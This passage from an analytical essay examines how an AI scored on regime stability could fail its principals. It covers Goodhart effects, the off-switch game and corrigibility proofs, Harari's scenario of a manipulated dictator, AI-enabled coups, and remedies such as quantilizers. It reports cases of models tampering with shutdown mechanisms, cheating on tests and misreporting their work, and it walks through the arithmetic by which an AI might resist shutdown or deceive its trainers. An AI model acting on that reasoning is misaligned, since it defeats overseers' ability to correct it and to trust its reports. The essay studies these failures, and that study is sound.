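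Automation may reduce the danger from the security forces. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) points out that a government cannot antagonise its police and soldiers too much, because they can refuse orders, overthrow it or let others do so. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons would weaken these checks. To the ruler, the 2 per cent risk of a coup would seem to fall, but some of that risk would now come from the people who control the machines, and perhaps from the machines themselves. Nobody has the data to estimate how much.

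### Rulers who endanger their own regimes

The risk from a ruler's errors can grow as he eliminates his enemies. Egorov and Sonin (2026), in *Why Did Putin Invade Ukraine?*, present a formal model of this process, which they call "degenerate autocracy". Repression reduces the immediate threat to the ruler, but once he has jailed or killed his rivals, he can expect the same treatment if he falls. With more to lose, he cares more about his subordinates' loyalty and less about their competence, and he makes worse decisions. He is eventually left with the guidance of sycophants, according to Kellogg Insight's *How Autocracies Unravel*.

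According to Forking Paths' *How Tyrants Fall*, two thirds of personalist dictators, who rule without a strong party or army to constrain them, end up in prison, in exile or dead after losing power.

A simplified example with invented numbers shows how higher stakes change the ruler's choice of adviser, and why the result may be bad for his party.

| Chance per year | Competent adviser | Loyal adviser |
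|---|---|---|
| The adviser helps to replace the ruler, and the party stays in power | 1.5% | 0.5% |
| A disastrous decision brings down both ruler and party | 0.5% | 1% |
| Total risk to the ruler | 2% | 1.5% |
| Total risk to the party | 0.5% | 1% |

Suppose the competent adviser's better decisions are worth 5 a year to the ruler. If losing office would mean a comfortable retirement and a loss of only 200, the extra half a percentage point of risk is an expected loss of 1 a year, so he hires the competent adviser. If he has killed enough people that he would lose 2,000, the expected loss is 10 a year, and he hires the loyal one. He switches when the loss from leaving office reaches 1,000. With the loyal adviser, he is safer than he would be with the competent one, but his party is in twice as much danger.

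An AI that defines the regime as the ruler would endorse that choice, while one that defines it as the party would oppose it, and each would be right by its own definition.

The spiral follows from the model's assumptions, but the model doesn't show how often real regimes go through it. Kellogg Insight's examples include Nicholas II's entry into the First World War and Saddam Hussein's invasion of Kuwait. Nicholas's decision led to the fall of the Russian monarchy, but Saddam stayed in power for more than twelve years after his. People also remember these cases because they went badly, so a fair test would have to include isolated rulers who made no great mistake.

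An AI could in principle break the spiral, since it might give competent advice without wanting the ruler's job. But if the ruler rewards it for advice he likes, he will train it to be a sycophant too.

### Orders to reform, retire or switch the system off

An AI judged on regime stability can treat a ruler's own reforms as a threat. Suppose he legalises demonstrations and orders officials to settle disputes, and they resolve 300 of a province's 1,000 grievances. People are now less afraid, so 20 per cent of the remaining grievances become incidents, up from 10 per cent. With the 0.90 multiplier unchanged, the instability score rises from 90 to 700 × 0.20 × 0.90 = 126. The AI would therefore advise against the reforms, even though they reduced the number of grievances.

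The effect of a ruler's retirement on the AI's objective depends on how that objective defines the regime. If the regime is the ruler, his departure ends it, so an order to prepare for his retirement has the same effect on the objective as a successful coup. The same order could help if the regime is the party, because an orderly handover could reduce the risk of a contested succession.

Under every definition of stability, an order to switch off the AI threatens the goal if the AI calculates that its own work is useful. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) argues that most goals are impossible to achieve after shutdown, so staying on is useful for almost any goal, even to an AI that does not value its own existence. It quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "you can't fetch the coffee if you are dead". Suppose the stability AI calculates that its work lowers the yearly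 risk from 5 to 4 per cent. Switching it off would add one percentage point, as much as the entire risk of an uprising, so an official who proposed it would look very dangerous to the AI.

The main theoretical answer is to make the AI uncertain about what its owner wants. *The Veto Variable* cites the off-switch game, a model by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and colleagues. In this model, an uncertain AI has a reason to preserve its off switch, because a human's decision to use it is evidence that continuing would be bad.

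Suppose the AI gives an 80 per cent chance that staying on is worth +1 to the ruler and a 20 per cent chance that it is worth −2. Disabling the switch is then worth 0.8 − 0.4 = +0.4 on average. If the ruler always used the switch when he should and never when he shouldn't, leaving it in place would be worth +0.8, so the AI should leave it alone. If he chose wrongly with probability e, leaving it in place would be worth

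0.8 − 1.2e,

which is less than 0.4 once e exceeds one third.

In Egorov and Sonin's model, a dictator who has purged his competent advisers makes more mistakes. In the off-switch game, those mistakes would give an AI less reason to respect his decision to switch it off. Neither model contains this combined argument, and no experiment has tested it. A fixed survival objective also removes much of the uncertainty that the off-switch game depends on, since the AI already has its goal and could treat itself as the better judge of what serves it.

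*ShutdownMod* (2026) cites tests in which some current models tampered with a shutdown mechanism to complete an unfinished task. It also warns that models can behave differently when they detect a test, and that fixed shutdown scenarios can leak into training data. Nobody has reported shutdown tampering in a system managing a government's security.

### Harari's manipulated dictator

In the most dramatic version of the danger, the AI governs through the dictator. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within*, argues that autocrats have always faced the greatest danger from powerful subordinates. He says that no Roman emperor fell to a democratic revolution, but subordinates assassinated, overthrew or manipulated dozens of them. Anyone who controls a ruler with total power controls the state, and Harari thinks paranoid rulers are relatively easy to manipulate.

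In his 2024 book *Nexus*, Yuval Noah Harari imagines a security algorithm that wakes a dictator at night, warns him that his defence minister is about to kill him, and asks for permission to kill the minister first. The dictator can't check the claim. Trusting the algorithm would let it use him to remove anyone, but ignoring a true warning could get him killed by morning.

In the SpotMedia interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, Harari says that an AI that had learned to manipulate an American president could still face opposition from Congress, the courts, state governors and the media, whereas in a dictatorship it would need to manipulate only one person. SuperSummary's study guide *Nexus* quotes him calling dictators "the weakest spot in humanity's anti-AI shield".

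A review of Harari's *Nexus* on Barcelona's city website, barcelona.cat, objects that he credits AI with agency and intent that it doesn't have. This objection applies to an AI that wants to rule, but it is weaker against one that only optimizes a stability score, which could produce the scene with the defence minister without wanting anything for itself.

Suppose 50 people are powerful enough to lead a coup, and each year there is a 2 per cent chance that one of them is plotting. The AI detects 99 per cent of plotters and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everyone else. On average it flags 0.02 plotters and 0.5 innocent people a year, so about 25 of every 26 alarms are false. If the ruler acts on every alarm, he removes an innocent member of his inner circle roughly every two years. Most of these removals are not followed by a coup, so they look successful. But the survivors learn that loyalty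 doesn't protect them, which gives them a reason to attempt a coup before he removes them.

The ruler's own errors also account for part of the risk in the example. An AI protecting the party could reduce that risk by controlling what the ruler sees and decides. An AI protecting the ruler could do the same if it found that he was safer making fewer decisions. He would keep his title and palace but become the puppet Harari describes, because the AI followed its objective.

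This remains an argument, with no known case of an AI manipulating a head of government to keep him in power or to replace him. Harari himself says in a short transcript that the people at the top don't yet trust the algorithm enough for this to happen. Paranoia could also work against his argument, because a ruler who suspects his own brother may also suspect the engineers who built the AI and refuse to give it the access it would need.

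### Coups in which people use AI

Harari's scenario differs from an AI-enabled coup, in which people use AI to take power for themselves. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, analyses such coups. Seizing a state has always required the cooperation of many people, such as soldiers who follow orders and officials who keep the offices running. If AI can do their work, a small group may no longer need them. The paper identifies three main dangers: AI systems openly loyal to one leader, systems with secret loyalties that are hard to detect, and exclusive access for a few people to the most powerful capabilities.

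*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) includes both kinds of event in its account of AI-enabled coups, in which the actor could be the AI itself, people with privileged access to it, people who gained access without permission, or some combination. The distinction still matters when choosing a safeguard. Reliable obedience would prevent the takeover in Harari's scenario, where the AI escapes its owner's control, but it is what the plotters need in the scenarios of Davidson and colleagues. A security chief with the right password could order the system that protects the palace to lock the ruler inside.

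An investigator could tell a Goodhart failure from secret manipulation by asking who set the goal. If the AI recommended arresting half the cabinet because that improved its stability score, changing the objective might stop it. If a minister had secretly instructed it to recommend the arrests, the objective would look correct to anyone who inspected it, and the remedy would be to find the minister.

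Both scenarios are forecasts. The evidence that coups need many helpers comes from history, but how soon AI could replace those helpers is uncertain.

### Naming the ruler, requiring obedience or limiting the AI to advice

Naming the ruler in the objective would make clear whom the AI should protect and prevent it from acting against him for the good of the party. But the AI would then treat every plausible successor as a permanent threat, and the country would be left unprepared for the ruler's death. Naming the office instead would avoid this, but the AI would start protecting the winner of a coup as soon as he took office.

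The named ruler also could not easily change his mind. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, including the ability to set new goals later. A ruler whose AI would resist his retirement has lost some control even if the AI protects him perfectly. The paper adds that control is always relative to who has it and at what level, so a ruler can control his secret police while losing control over whether he retires.

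*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) makes the broader objection that autonomous AI will eventually make authoritarian states less secure, despite efforts to align it. States control people partly by threatening to punish them, and the paper argues that such threats don't work on AI. Its prediction seems too confident, because developers can retrain an AI without threatening it. But a ruler who named himself in the objective could not be sure that training had made the AI loyal to him.

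A duty to obey stop commands is a better answer to the shutdown problem, but a penalty for disobedience isn't enough. In the earlier example of the crowd, the ruler's loss from an uprising was 10,000 if he looked 20 years ahead and 50,000 if he looked 100 years ahead. Suppose that switching off the AI during a crisis would add 5 percentage points to the risk of an uprising. The expected loss from obeying would be 500 with the shorter horizon and 2,500 with the longer one, so a penalty of 1,000 would secure obedience only in the first case. A stop command needs priority over every other objective. *The Law of Stop* (2026) cites a proof by Alessio Benavoli and colleagues that no ordinary utility scale can express an absolute ban on disobeying one, because the penalty would have to be infinitely larger than any reward.

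*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion. It proves that no single reward function can satisfy all five standard criteria for an AI that accepts correction in every environment the paper considers. It instead proposes separate rewards in strict order of priority, with the safety rewards ranked above the task reward. The result concerns idealised agents, and a security ministry that wanted such an agent would still have to build it.

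Even a perfect ranking doesn't settle whom the AI should obey. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) requires an agent not to try to prevent shutdown requests in specified circumstances, since different behaviour may be desirable in different situations. For a stability AI, the hard part is specifying those circumstances. If it obeys anyone at the console, plotters only need to reach the console to shut it down. If it obeys only the ruler, nobody can stop it when he is ill, captured or ordering a massacre. If it decides for itself whether a request is legitimate, it has to choose between rival claimants to power. The Law of Stop notes that Benavoli's solution works only if the surrounding systems can cope with the shutdown, which is doubtful if the police rely on the AI.

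Another design would make shutdown the AI's main goal, an idea that *The Law of Stop* attributes to Vincent Conitzer. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* describes how this could go wrong if training leads the AI to value steps towards shutdown for their own sake. The AI may then stay on to keep taking those steps.

An AI that only advises could not arrest ministers or lock doors by itself, but it could still bring about Harari's scenario, in which the defence minister dies on the dictator's order. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that people can also lose control through small, apparently sensible decisions that each save time or money. A ministry might first read the AI's reports, then let it rank them, and finally approve its recommendations in batches because nobody has time to check them. Officials would still formally make every decision, as they did in Xinjiang.

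An advisory system is safest for a ruler who can ask someone else whether the defence minister is really plotting. A ruler far along Egorov and Sonin's spiral has few people left to ask, and they have reason to fear that contradicting the AI would raise their own threat scores.

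## Whether better measures, limits or more capable models prevent these failures

Governments keep buying AI for internal security, which suggests that it doesn't always fail them. Any remedy therefore raises two separate questions: whether it helps the AI serve the ruler's goal, and whether that goal serves the people he rules. If the ruler is cruel, helping the AI serve his goal would do those people more harm.

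### Evidence that AI helps autocrats

*AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) provides the best evidence that AI works for an autocratic government. It links 9,267 episodes of unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, taken from an automated database of news reports, to local security agencies' purchases of facial-recognition AI.

Places buy more police AI after unrest, so Beraja and colleagues used the weather to estimate its effect rather than simply comparing places with more and less of it. An algorithm searched 18 weather variables for the combinations that best predicted local unrest, especially on days when people were also protesting elsewhere in China. Weather that favoured protest had less effect in places that already owned more police AI. An increase of one standard deviation in a place's stock of police AI cut the effect of such weather by about a quarter. A similar increase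 in AI and high-resolution cameras together cut it by at least half, while cameras alone did not effectively suppress unrest. AI bought by other public bodies, such as schools and hospitals, had no clear effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect well-run local governments.

Cutting the effect of weather on protest by a quarter reduces total protest by much less than a quarter. If good protest weather normally adds 20 incidents in a season, it would add 15 in the place with more AI. The basic result is also significant only at the 10 per cent level, though it strengthens when the analysis accounts for population. News reports may miss some unrest, but counts from other sources, such as Radio Free Asia, were similar. The researchers don't claim that China's stability rests mainly on AI.

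The purchases also improved the technology. Two years after their first security contract with a place that had recent unrest, firms had produced about 49 per cent more software and were about three times as likely to start exporting. Police forces that bought AI hired fewer officers a year later, so a ruler has fewer officers who might take bribes or refuse orders.

AI could also let a ruler bypass subordinates who lie, for instance by reading citizens' complaints directly. Farrell quotes Yuval Noah Harari's 2018 argument that dictatorships' desire to concentrate all information in one place, a handicap in the twentieth century, may become their decisive advantage. If both arguments are right, a ruler with AI faces fewer protests, depends on fewer officials and knows more about his country than any of his predecessors.

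This is strong evidence about AI as a tool that police operate. Facial recognition identified people, but nobody had given it a stability score to improve or let it choose how to improve one.

### The case that AI feeds a ruler's delusions

Farrell, Newman and Wallace (2022), in *Spirals of Delusion*, reach nearly the opposite conclusion by treating governments as feedback systems that act, find out what happened and adjust. In a democracy, voters, newspapers and opposition parties supply the feedback, often badly but in public. An autocracy blocks most of these sources and relies on a few numbers. An AI that learns from those numbers will reflect the leader's assumptions back at him. An AI trained on arrest records, for example, can fall into the feedback loop of predictive policing. Democracies have such loops too, but the people harmed have some chance of forcing a correction.

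Their account of Wuhan suggests that machine data does not free a ruler from depending on his subordinates. After the SARS outbreak of 2003, China built an internet-based system for reporting diseases directly to Beijing, but local people had to enter the cases. When a similar disease appeared in late 2019, Wuhan's authorities did not use the system. They punished the doctor who first reported the disease and kept announcing "no new cases" until important local political meetings had ended.

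Farrell and colleagues also describe Xi Jinping's campaign against rural poverty, which he presented as a victory for big data and AI. He later acknowledged that officials had moved poor villagers into city flats to improve the figures, and he questioned uniform numerical targets. This example partly counts against their argument, since Xi did find out what officials had done.

Farrell later called the essay's arguments "plausibility claims" and pointed to Eddie Yang's finding that repression damages the data a censorship AI learns from. A reader commenting under that post raised a harder objection. The Party has governed since 1949 without good data on public opinion, and the reader credited its survival to the cohesion that revolution and civil war gave its leaders and army. Bad information can therefore be a disaster for the people without ending the regime. During the Great Leap Forward,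 officials reported greatly exaggerated harvests, which contributed to a famine that killed tens of millions of people, but the Party stayed in power.

Rulers surrounded by loyalists deceived themselves long before AI. An essay in The New York Times (2026) adds that they often respond to failure by taking bigger risks. Farrell and colleagues need to show that AI makes this worse, but the evidence since 2022 is mixed. Carrozza, Bruni and colleagues (2026) report in *AI is neither the autocrat's silver bullet nor democracy's death sentence* that incidents of dissent in China have kept rising even as digital control has deepened. Their figures come from the China Dissent Monitor, which counts protests independently of the state.

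Rising dissent is compatible with the findings of Beraja and colleagues. If grievances in the example province rose from 1,000 to 1,500 while AI cut the share that become incidents from 10 to 8 per cent, incidents would rise from 100 to 120. Without the AI, there would have been 150. Carrozza and colleagues accept that surveillance may be preventing some dissent. They think AI has neither given established autocracies total control nor weakened them, and they worry more about governments that are just becoming autocratic. China spent decades building networks of neighbourhood committees and local police, but a new autocrat can buy much of the surveillance ready-made.

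On balance, AI probably makes protest somewhat rarer in China. Nobody has shown that it has made the regime safer over the long run, or that it has brought down any regime.

### Several measures and independent data

Averaging several measures reduces random error. In the earlier example, a district that scored 4 had an expected danger of 2. If the ministry averages three measures with independent errors, the error variance falls to one third, and a district that averages 4 has an expected danger of 3. If the errors correlate at 0.9, the expected danger is only about 2.1, so the two extra measures add almost nothing.

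Extra measures also do little to stop the AI from using fear to reduce complaints. Suppose the ministry averages protests, petitions and online complaints. Resolving 30 per cent of grievances lowers all three by 30 per cent, but frightening half the complainants into silence lowers all three by 50 per cent, so the AI would still score better by using fear. A better second measure is one that gets worse when officials frighten people, such as hospital admissions for injuries in police custody. Training on several objectives also has a drawback. Maier, Maier and David (2025) point out in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that today's general-purpose models already go through several stages of training with partly conflicting objectives, which makes their safety harder to guarantee.

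Data from outside the government can expose false official figures. In a 2022 article, the economist Luis Martínez compared the economic growth governments reported with the growth in night-time light satellites recorded. For the same increase in light, autocracies reported more growth than democracies, and none of the many other factors he tested explained the difference. He estimated that autocracies overstate their yearly growth by about 35 per cent, so they would report real growth of 3 per cent as about 4 per cent. This average across many countries can't prove that a particular government lied in a particular year.

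Officials use such checks too. Li Keqiang, later China's premier, reportedly told the American ambassador in 2007 that his province's output figures were "man-made", and that he watched electricity use, rail freight and bank lending instead. These checks work only while nobody's career depends on them. By 2012, executives in China were telling reporters that local officials had pressed power companies to hide a slowdown in electricity use. Night-time light would also become unreliable if Beijing began promoting officials for it, because counties would buy street lamps to raise their readings.

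Satellites cannot measure discontent, but an auditor can estimate how many incidents a register leaves out without finding them all. Suppose the auditor collects 50 incidents in the example province from hospitals and foreign news reports, and finds only 10 of them in the register. The register then holds about one incident in five, so if it lists 20, the true number is about 100. The true number is probably higher still, because large incidents are more likely to appear in both the register and the auditor's collection.

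This would catch blocked and deleted reports, but not protests that people were too afraid to hold, because those leave no record. A better count also doesn't determine how the ruler responds. He could pay the missing wages or arrest more of the people who asked for them.

### Quantilizers and early stopping

A ministry could limit how hard the AI pursues the measure instead of improving the measure itself. Jessica Taylor, then a researcher at MIRI, proposed one such limit, the quantilizer, in 2015 for objectives that leave out something the owners care about. Her example of the danger was an AI whose objective is to make money on the stock market, regardless of whether it causes a crash.

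A quantilizer starts with the plans that people might ordinarily make, ranks them by score and picks one at random from the top fraction, q. No plan then becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was in ordinary practice. For any kind of harm, therefore,

expected harm ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under ordinary practice.

Suppose the AI in the province considers 10,000 plans each day, and their scores follow a normal distribution. One plan, such as mass arrests, would be disastrous but happens to get the highest score.

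| How the AI chooses | Average score, in standard deviations above an ordinary plan | Chance of disaster per day | Chance of disaster within a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| The best plan | at least 3.9 | 100% | 100% |
| At random from the top 1% | 2.7 | 1% | 97% |
| At random from the top 10% | 1.8 | 0.1% | 31% |
| At random from all plans | 0 | 0.01% | 4% |

For a single decision, a quantilizer that chooses from the top 1 per cent keeps about two thirds of the gain in score and cuts the chance of disaster by a factor of 100. But the risk accumulates when the AI decides every day, so a quantilizer suits rare, important decisions better than daily policing.

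*Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (2017) analyses a similar agent in a world where some states show a falsely high reward. In a simple case where the agent can stay in any state it chooses and few states are corrupt, its average loss compared with the best policy is close to zero. Randomizing helps because the corrupt states tend to be the ones a maximizer looks for. If the corrupt states were scattered at random, randomizing would achieve nothing.

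The guarantee is only as good as the ordinary practice the AI learns from. Under China's petition rankings, officials routinely intercepted petitioners and bribed clerks to delete their entries. If 100 of the 10,000 plans falsify the register, and those plans score highest, an AI that picks from the top 1 per cent will falsify it every time. Similarly, a quantilizer trained on the conduct of a police force that tortures suspects would treat torture as an ordinary plan.

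Early stopping limits the training instead of the choice. Maier and colleagues argue that nobody can know in advance when further optimization will start to do harm. They therefore recommend stopping training early enough to leave a safety margin, or using a less capable model. But developers who can't tell when the harm will start also can't tell how early is early enough. Maier and colleagues consider severe failure a plausible default because the gap between goal and measure can grow in so many directions, though this again depends on the unmeasured tail of the errors.

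A ministry could also cap the target, so that the AI gains nothing by pushing the province's score below 63. Officials can reach 63 honestly by resolving 30 per cent of grievances, as in the earlier example, or they can report 63 per cent of incidents instead of 90. The cap removes the incentive for extreme measures, but the AI can still choose whichever route is easier.

Demski and Garrabrant suggest that as optimization grows, regressional failures start to appear first, followed in rough order by causal, extremal and adversarial ones. If so, a moderate limit on optimization would do more to prevent mass arrests than to prevent blocked reports. They also point out that adversaries have a reason to wait until testing ends to start manipulating. A trouble-free pilot in one county is therefore weak evidence that county chiefs won't game the system later.

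### Human approval and dropping the target

Requiring a person to approve each action should stop some drastic ones, such as an order to arrest a whole crowd. Anastasopoulos and Lian report that China's rules for generative AI already require human review of politically sensitive functions, and that big platforms must file details of their recommendation algorithms in a national registry. Major updates can trigger a security review. These rules protect the state from AI that might stir up the public, but that doesn't mean they protect people from the state's mistakes.

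Approval also depends on the reviewer's incentives. Suppose an officer loses 1 point for approving a needless arrest and 1,000 points, perhaps his career, for rejecting an arrest that would have prevented a riot. He minimises his expected loss by approving whenever the chance of a riot exceeds 0.1 per cent. The AI in the earlier example recommended arresting a crowd only when the chance of an uprising exceeded 0.2 per cent, so if both use the same estimates, the officer will approve every arrest it recommends.

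Even a conscientious reviewer would see only what they are given. An order to transfer an honest police chief looks routine, and the reviewer can't read a petition that somebody deleted last month. If the AI earns its reward only for proposals the reviewer approves, approval becomes another measure, and the AI may learn to word its proposals to win approval.

Dropping the target reduces gaming further, because neither officials nor AI systems are then rewarded for changing the number. The ministry can still collect the number, which may become more informative. But after China stopped ranking regions by how many petitioners came from them, officials still had a reason to intercept people who could expose their misconduct.

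Rulers set targets because they can't watch every official, so without targets they would need another way to judge both the officials and the AI. If a minister rated the AI's monthly reports instead, his satisfaction would become the measure, and reports of a calm province would probably please him most.

### Whether a capable model will do what the ruler means

One argument is that the failures described so far occur mostly in systems given only a number to maximize, and that a model that understood its instructions would not need most of these safeguards. The agent that circled a lagoon in a boat-racing game had no concept of a race. A current language model can explain much of what ministers mean by stability and why emptying the petition register would not achieve it. It can also discuss Goodhart's law, ask about an unclear order and warn that protests may be falling only because people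 are afraid. A ministry could describe the goal to it in words instead of training it on a stability score. During training, people can also mark down answers that follow the letter of a request but miss its point.

The view is right that a model can know what someone wants, but the model may not be trained to pursue it. Maier and colleagues call the common belief that a trained model satisfies its training objective the "Objective Satisfaction Assumption". They argue that this assumption fails for three reasons: the model can't represent the ideal behaviour exactly, it learns from limited data, and training ends before it finds the best solution. Even an objective that expressed the ruler's wishes perfectly would therefore not guarantee a model that followed them. The argument does not show how large the resulting errors are, and for many tasks they may be too small to matter.

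In a 2025 test cited by Maier and colleagues, researchers told reasoning models, including OpenAI's o3 and DeepSeek-R1, to win against a chess engine. Once the models inferred that they couldn't win legally, they often exploited flaws in the chess software to register a win. The instruction to win could be read as allowing this. METR reported a clearer case in June 2025. After o3 cheated on a programming task, METR's testers asked the model ten times whether it had acted as the user intended, and it answered no every time.

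Greater capability had not prevented these failures by 2026, when GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's tests and OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Developers often train models by rewarding them for passing technical tests like these. A model that nobody had trained to raise a stability score might therefore follow a minister's intent more faithfully, but there appears to be no published test of this.

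Better understanding can also make a model's gaming harder to catch. Suppose that in training an honest answer earns 5, while gaming earns 10 if the trainers miss it and loses 20 if they notice. If they notice with probability d, gaming earns 10 − 30d on average, which is more than 5 whenever d is below one sixth. A capable model can raise d by helping the trainers check answers, or lower it by predicting what they will overlook.

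It also matters whose meaning the model understands. A county chief who asks it to "tidy up" the petition figures may mean something Beijing would forbid. Maier and colleagues add that people rarely have a single consistent set of preferences to discover.

If a model understood the ruler's intention and pursued it faithfully, the Goodhart problem would largely disappear for him. That could be the worst outcome for his opponents, because the errors and evasions that now protect some of them would disappear too. A model that understood an order to round up critics and refused it would protect them, but it would no longer be carrying out the ruler's intention.

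### What the remedies need from critics and auditors

| Remedy | Failures it reduces | Failures it leaves | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several measures | Random error, and tricks that move only one number | Fear, which lowers every count of complaints | A measure that worsens when people are silenced |
| Independent data | Blocked, deleted and invented reports | Grievances that nobody dares to voice | Collectors who don't answer to the officials they check |
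| Quantilizers | Rare, extreme plans | Abuses that are already common | Examples of good practice |
| Early stopping or a capped target | Extreme measures | Cheap tricks that need little optimization | Some view of the goal, to know when to stop |
| Human approval | Drastic actions that a person can recognize | False inputs and harmful acts that look routine | Reviewers who can safely refuse |
| Dropping the target | Gaming for reward | Errors, and private reasons to hide complaints | Another way to judge officials and the AI |
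| More capable models | Misunderstood orders | Gaming that training rewarded | Trainers who can recognize gaming |

A closed regime can supply some of what the last column lists. It can buy satellite images, install air monitors and send inspectors from the capital. Farrell notes that authoritarian governments also run opinion polls that only officials may read, because they want to know public opinion without revealing it to the public. In China, journalists at the state news agency Xinhua write confidential reports for the leadership as well as public news.

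These channels help most with facts that people can report without needing courage. A poll works only if respondents believe that an honest answer is safe, and an approval requirement works only if the officer can refuse without losing his job. Outside auditors need permission to publish, or at least to tell the ruler something he doesn't want to hear. Farrell suggests that authoritarian governments have a hidden dependence on the more accurate information that freer countries produce.

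A ruler may have a good self-interested reason to refuse a free press, even if it would improve his measures. Suppose that with a free press in the example province, officials resolve 30 per cent of open grievances each year, but people also organise more easily, so 20 per cent of the rest become incidents. Without a free press, officials resolve no grievances but hold incidents to 2 per cent of them. Using the earlier invented weights of 1 for a grievance and 20 for an incident, the danger to the regime in the first year is 3,500 with the press and 1,400 without it.

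Repression leaves the ruler safer than a free press would for seven years. In the eighth, the backlog of grievances raises the danger to 11,200, slightly above the 11,000 he would face with a free press. By then the province would have 8,000 people with unresolved grievances instead of about 2,200. A ruler who doubts he will last eight years would choose repression even if his AI gave him perfect information and did exactly what he meant.
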